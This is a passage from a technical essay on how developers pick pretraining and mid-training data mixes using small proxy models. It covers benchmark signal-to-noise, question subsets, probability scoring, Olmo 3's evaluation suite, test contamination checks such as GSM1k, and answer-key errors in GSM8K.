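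The best number of times to repeat training data can change with model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained on the same Wikipedia-derived text, repeated different numbers of times. At 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower prediction error than 24. At 80 million, 24 repetitions were better, by a clear margin. Measuring the smaller models more precisely would not have revealed this reversal, because scores at one size don't show how the advantage changes with size. OLMo 2 also tested repeated data. Even if a second copy of the math data truly helped its 7-billion-parameter model, a developer could not assume the same for a model several times larger.

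The evidence on mid-training is thinner. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mix chosen on an 8-billion-parameter model beat a hand-tuned mix when used for a 16-billion-parameter model. The chosen mix was therefore good at the larger size, though not necessarily the best. Olmo 3's developers assumed that their recipe would carry over across a larger gap in size. They developed it on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to one with 32 billion.

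### The signal-to-noise ratio

A developer can't calculate decision accuracy for a new project without training the large models, which is the expense that small models are supposed to avoid. Heineman and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs only the small ones. They define two quantities for each benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, over models trained on different mixes;

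noise = standard deviation of a model's last few checkpoints / its average score.

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal, which is the range of scores across mixes divided by their average, over the noise, which is the typical change in a single model's score between late checkpoints divided by the same average. Suppose that models trained on several mixes average 60% on a benchmark, with scores from 57% to 63%. The signal is 6/60 = 0.10. If a single model's score typically moves by 1.5 points between late checkpoints, the noise is 1.5/60 = 0.025 and the ratio is 4. On a second benchmark the models average 40%, with scores from 38% to 42%, so the signal is again 0.10. The score there moves by only 0.4 points between checkpoints, so the noise is 0.01 and the ratio is 10. The second benchmark separates the mixes better even though its scores are closer together.

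Two real benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, show the same contrast. Their signals were similar, at 0.056 and 0.054, but CommonsenseQA had more than twice as much noise, so its signal-to-noise ratio was about 6, compared with about 14 for MMLU.

Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal alone and noise alone correlated poorly with it. A correlation of 0.79 corresponds to an R² of 0.63, but an appendix to the same paper gives 0.57 for the same measure of signal and doesn't explain the difference. Heineman and colleagues chose this definition of signal from more than 20 candidates because it predicted decision accuracy best, which introduces some selection bias. The runner-up did almost exactly as well, so the bias can't be large.

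For 1-billion-parameter models, the ratio for GSM8K was only 1.2, so the spread between the best and worst of 25 corpora was barely larger than the movement between checkpoints. At the size and training length of OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 8.2. GSM8K was therefore much more suitable for the OLMo 2 team than for someone working with small models. But 8.2 overstates how well GSM8K separates OLMo 2's mixes, because its signal comes from open models built by different organisations, which differ more than the mixes do.

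On a small subset, the ratio is also flawed because its signal includes noise from the choice of questions. OLMo 2's four general mixes without added math or instruction data scored from 24.5% to 30.5% on GSM\*, a spread of 6 points. With the checkpoint noise that Heineman and colleagues measured for this model, the ratio would be 4, which looks good. But four equally good mixes would typically spread over about 4.6 points on 200 random questions, so most of the observed spread could be due to chance.

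### Chosen subsets and random subsets

Heineman and colleagues also challenge the advice to use more questions. They ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and added them to a subset one at a time, starting with the highest. The first 16 subjects gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full benchmark. For AutoBencher, a large set of questions written by a language model, the best 6 subtasks beat the full set by 5 points. Each subset had fewer than half the questions in its full set.

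This works because a noisy subtask adds random variation to the average without helping to separate the models. Faulty questions might be one cause of the noise. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because about 7 would be expected there by chance.

The gain from choosing the best subtasks would probably be somewhat smaller on a new set of mixes, since Heineman and colleagues seem to have used the same 25 corpora both to rank the subtasks and to measure the improvement.

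A random sample of 200 questions has no such advantage. On average, it contains good and bad questions in the same proportions as the full set, so it has the same underlying ability to separate mixes but more random error. When Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets from six benchmarks, every benchmark improved as the subsets grew to about 1,000 questions, and beyond that the gains tailed off for some. GSM\* is well below that size. Even the 16 chosen MMLU subjects, if they are of average size, contain about 3,900 questions, nearly 20 times as many as GSM\*.

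Past 1,000 questions, the choice of benchmark can matter more than the number of questions. A random sample of 1,000 ARC Easy questions gave higher decision accuracy than all 14,042 MMLU questions.

GSM8K has no subtasks to choose from, but a developer could look for individual questions that separate mixes well, drawing on training-split problems that are not in the mixes. This would require per-question scores from many earlier models. The developer would also have to check the chosen questions on new mixes, since some would have separated the old ones by luck.

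### Scoring by probability

Another way to get more information from each question is to replace right-or-wrong marks with a continuous score, usually bits per byte. The developer takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, given the question, and divides it by the answer's length in bytes. A lower score is better. If a model gives a 10-byte answer a probability of 1/32, the score is 5/10 = 0.5. If training on another mix raises the probability to 1/16, the score falls to 0.4. With right-or-wrong marking, both models might get the question wrong and receive the same mark.

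Heineman and colleagues used both kinds of score from 150-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models. The signal-to-noise ratios below are for the larger models.

| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, right or wrong | Decision accuracy, bits per byte | Signal-to-noise, right or wrong | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% | 1.2 | 7.0 |
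| Minerva MATH (harder math problems) | 51.0% | 90.0% | 1.9 | 88.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3% | 95.7% | 6.1 | 25.1 |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 73.3% | 72.7% | 4.2 | 8.8 |

When answers were marked only right or wrong, GSM8K was no better than chance for comparing training mixes, because models this small solve hardly any of its problems. Probability scoring helps most on such tasks and little on benchmarks that small models can already handle.

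Heineman and colleagues scored the large models, like the small ones, by bits per byte, so their 76.7% is for predicting which mix makes the correct answer more probable, not which mix gets more answers right. Magnusson and colleagues tested the two separately. On two programming benchmarks, the small models' probabilities correctly predicted which mix would make the large models more accurate about 80% of the time. On two math benchmarks, one of them GSM8K, the predictions were hardly better than chance. Decision accuracy on math rose above 80% only when the large models were also scored by probability. Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether a developer who wants correct answers may change the target in this way.

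For math, probability scoring reduces random error but may add systematic error. For example, a mix that contains GSM8K's training solutions could make the wording of the test solutions more probable without improving the model's arithmetic. Probability scoring was also less necessary for OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter models, because they solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the GSM\* questions.

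### How Olmo 3 revised the procedure

The Allen Institute's new method for Olmo 3 addresses several of these problems. Ettinger and colleagues built a set of benchmarks, OlmoBaseEval, for choosing among mixes. They collected 23,000 scores from 70 open models and grouped benchmarks that rank the models similarly, then moved a few by hand so that all the tasks in a group have the same format. The math group contains GSM8K, GSM Symbolic and MATH, a set of competition problems. GSM Symbolic consists of GSM8K problems with the names and numbers changed, some with extra steps. A data source that helps only with GSM8K now raises the math average a third as much as it raises the GSM8K score.

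Experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters use an "Easy" version of the suite, which scores benchmarks in bits per byte. The noisy benchmarks are also given more questions or removed.

The added web-only baseline runs account for a systematic error in OLMo 2's microanneals. MMLU rose in all seven published microanneals, but it also rose in the PT Mix run, which contained no new data sources, so some of the gain must come from annealing itself. The baseline runs also get this gain.

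Ettinger and colleagues also checked how well the models trained on full candidate mixes responded to fine-tuning. The best base model may not be the best after fine-tuning, and people will use the fine-tuned model. As a last safeguard, they ran the four held-out benchmarks on Olmo 3 only after its release.

### When the test set-up changes the ranking

A ranking can also depend on how the developer asks the questions. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compare six Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters that differ only in their pretraining corpora. They scored the models on the same tasks with two reasonable set-ups. One showed the model only the question and counted right answers, while the other listed the answer options and used the probability of the right one. The set-ups also combined the task scores differently. The two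 set-ups agreed on the order of only 3 of the 15 pairs of models, and the corpus that came first under one came last under the other.

Qian and colleagues choose between set-ups using three criteria: scores should rise during training, the best model should score far above chance relative to the noise between checkpoints, and the ranking of the models should stay stable from one checkpoint to the next. They applied these to 26 models in four languages, on 80 tasks, and compared set-ups that differ in a single choice. For the 2-billion-parameter models, scoring by the probability of the right answer won 93% of its comparisons with other metrics, and counting right answers won 6%. For three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 63% and 37%. At the smaller size, giving the model five solved examples beat giving it none 70% of the time. On tasks with written answers, which is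 GSM8K's format, sampling beat greedy decoding 64% of the time, but they tested this only in Norwegian.

These results fit the pattern in *DataDecide* and Heineman and colleagues' work, where probability scores help small models most. But Qian and colleagues had no larger models trained on the same corpora, so they could not check which set-up correctly predicts the winner. Their evidence on larger models comes from only three models, and they call it suggestive. They also acknowledge that a set-up could meet all three criteria while measuring only a narrow skill.

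### Training data that resembles the benchmark

Scores on GSM\* may have another systematic error, because some of OLMo 2's training data resembles the test. Four of the seven general mixes contain GSM8K's training problems, and the math in the microanneals includes those problems, altered copies of them or TinyGSM's imitations. This is legitimate, since OpenAI published the training problems for people to train on, but a higher score could mean that the model has improved at arithmetic in general or at GSM8K in particular.

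The training problems probably did little in the general mixes, where they make up 0.003% of the tokens. At least one of the three high-scoring mixes did not contain them, so at least two of the four mixes that did scored no more than 30.5%. The TinyGSM microanneals are harder to interpret. Both versions cover the same kind of problem, but the one with answers as code scored 25.0% and the one rewritten as prose scored 65.5%. The model may have learned to reason better from prose, to lay out answers in the way GSM8K expects, or both. The two scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

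The best-known test for this sort of problem is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), for which people wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Annotators shown one new problem among four from GSM8K picked it out 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 of the new problems and 4.1 of the old ones, so the new set is, if anything, slightly easier.

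Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that scores around 70%, a drop on tests of this size needs to exceed about 3.6 points to be significant, so many of the smaller drops could be due to chance. But nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, and chance wouldn't produce such a consistent pattern. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that these models had memorised some of it. The strongest models of the time showed almost no drop.

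Zhang and colleagues ran their tests before OLMo 2 came out. Their worst case is far smaller than the 35 points that OLMo 2 gained from math data, so memorised test questions could not plausibly account for that gain. But it is larger than most of the gaps between the microanneals that contained useful math. GSM1k also can't reveal whether training data has taught a model to handle GSM8K's style, because Zhang and colleagues imitated that style and such data would raise scores on both.

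The Olmo 3 report provides newer evidence, with scores for 12 base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on several math benchmarks. One benchmark is DeepMind Mathematics, a set of computer-generated school problems that are mostly short and contain no stories. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM Symbolic (%) | DeepMind Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 75.5 | 48.6 | 23.7 |
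| MiMo 7B | 74.3 | 53.3 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.5 | 45.1 | 23.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.1 | 38.8 | 16.2 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 61.0 | 35.5 | 32.2 |
| Gaperon 8B | 30.0 | 12.5 | 34.1 |

The 12 models rank almost identically on GSM8K and GSM Symbolic, with 64 of the 66 pairs in the same order. The gaps between scores are less stable. OLMo 2 is 1.4 points behind Gemma 2 on GSM8K and 6.3 points behind on GSM Symbolic, and Olmo 3's small lead over MiMo becomes a deficit of 4.7 points. Only 43 pairs (65%) are in the same order on GSM8K and DeepMind Mathematics. OLMo 2 ranks seventh on GSM8K and last on DeepMind Mathematics, while Gaperon goes from last to second.

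This is what one would expect if OLMo 2's math data improved GSM8K-style problems more than other math. But these models differ in nearly every way, including their pretraining data, and OLMo 2 may have been weak at bare calculation to begin with, so the result isn't proof. A cleaner test would score OLMo 2's own microanneals on DeepMind Mathematics.

### Errors in the answer key

Faulty questions in GSM8K also make a small gap harder to interpret. Judging by the check in *KisMATH*, a sample like GSM\* would contain about two wrong answers and two ambiguous questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* introduced "platinum" versions of GSM8K and other benchmarks, made by inspecting the questions that strong models seemed to get wrong and correcting or removing the faulty ones.

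Wrong answers in the key have little effect on a comparison of two mixes, because both models normally lose the same points and the gap shrinks by only about 1%. Ambiguous questions matter slightly more, since one model may read them as the contractors did and the other may not. Training on GSM8K's own training problems could teach that reading, because contractors from the same project wrote those problems. With two ambiguous questions on GSM\*, the effect is at most one percentage point. That can't make a gap significant by itself, but it could account for all of a one- or two-question lead.

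The errors become serious when scores are near 100%. A model that scores 97% on GSM\* has six questions marked wrong, and about four of those could be marked wrong because the questions are faulty. Two such models can hardly be ranked without a corrected answer key. OLMo 2's mixes were far from this limit, since they left at least 50 questions unsolved.

### Matching the benchmark as an aim

One reply to the worry about resemblance is that Walsh and colleagues wanted a high GSM8K score and did not hide the GSM8K-like sources they used. If the aim is to do well on problems of this kind, data that resembles them is the right data, and gains that come from the resemblance still count.

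The final scores support that narrower claim. From the pretrained checkpoint to the finished base model, the score rose by 43.4 points on the final GSM8K test. It rose by 46.0 points on GSM\*, if the averaged model with the best GSM\* score is the finished one. Nearly all of the improvement therefore carried over to questions that had played little or no part in the choice of mix.

The 1,119 held-back questions can show whether a mix merely suits the 200 questions in GSM\*. They can't show whether it suits only GSM8K, because they come from the same contractors and follow the same format. The results support the conclusion that OLMo 2's math data makes a 7-billion-parameter model much better at short arithmetic word problems in English. They don't show that the same data is best for algebra or for calculations without a story, or that a source which beat another by a few points on GSM\* would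 also beat it on those problems. To make those broader claims, the team would need to score the leading mixes on math problems that none of its data sources imitate.
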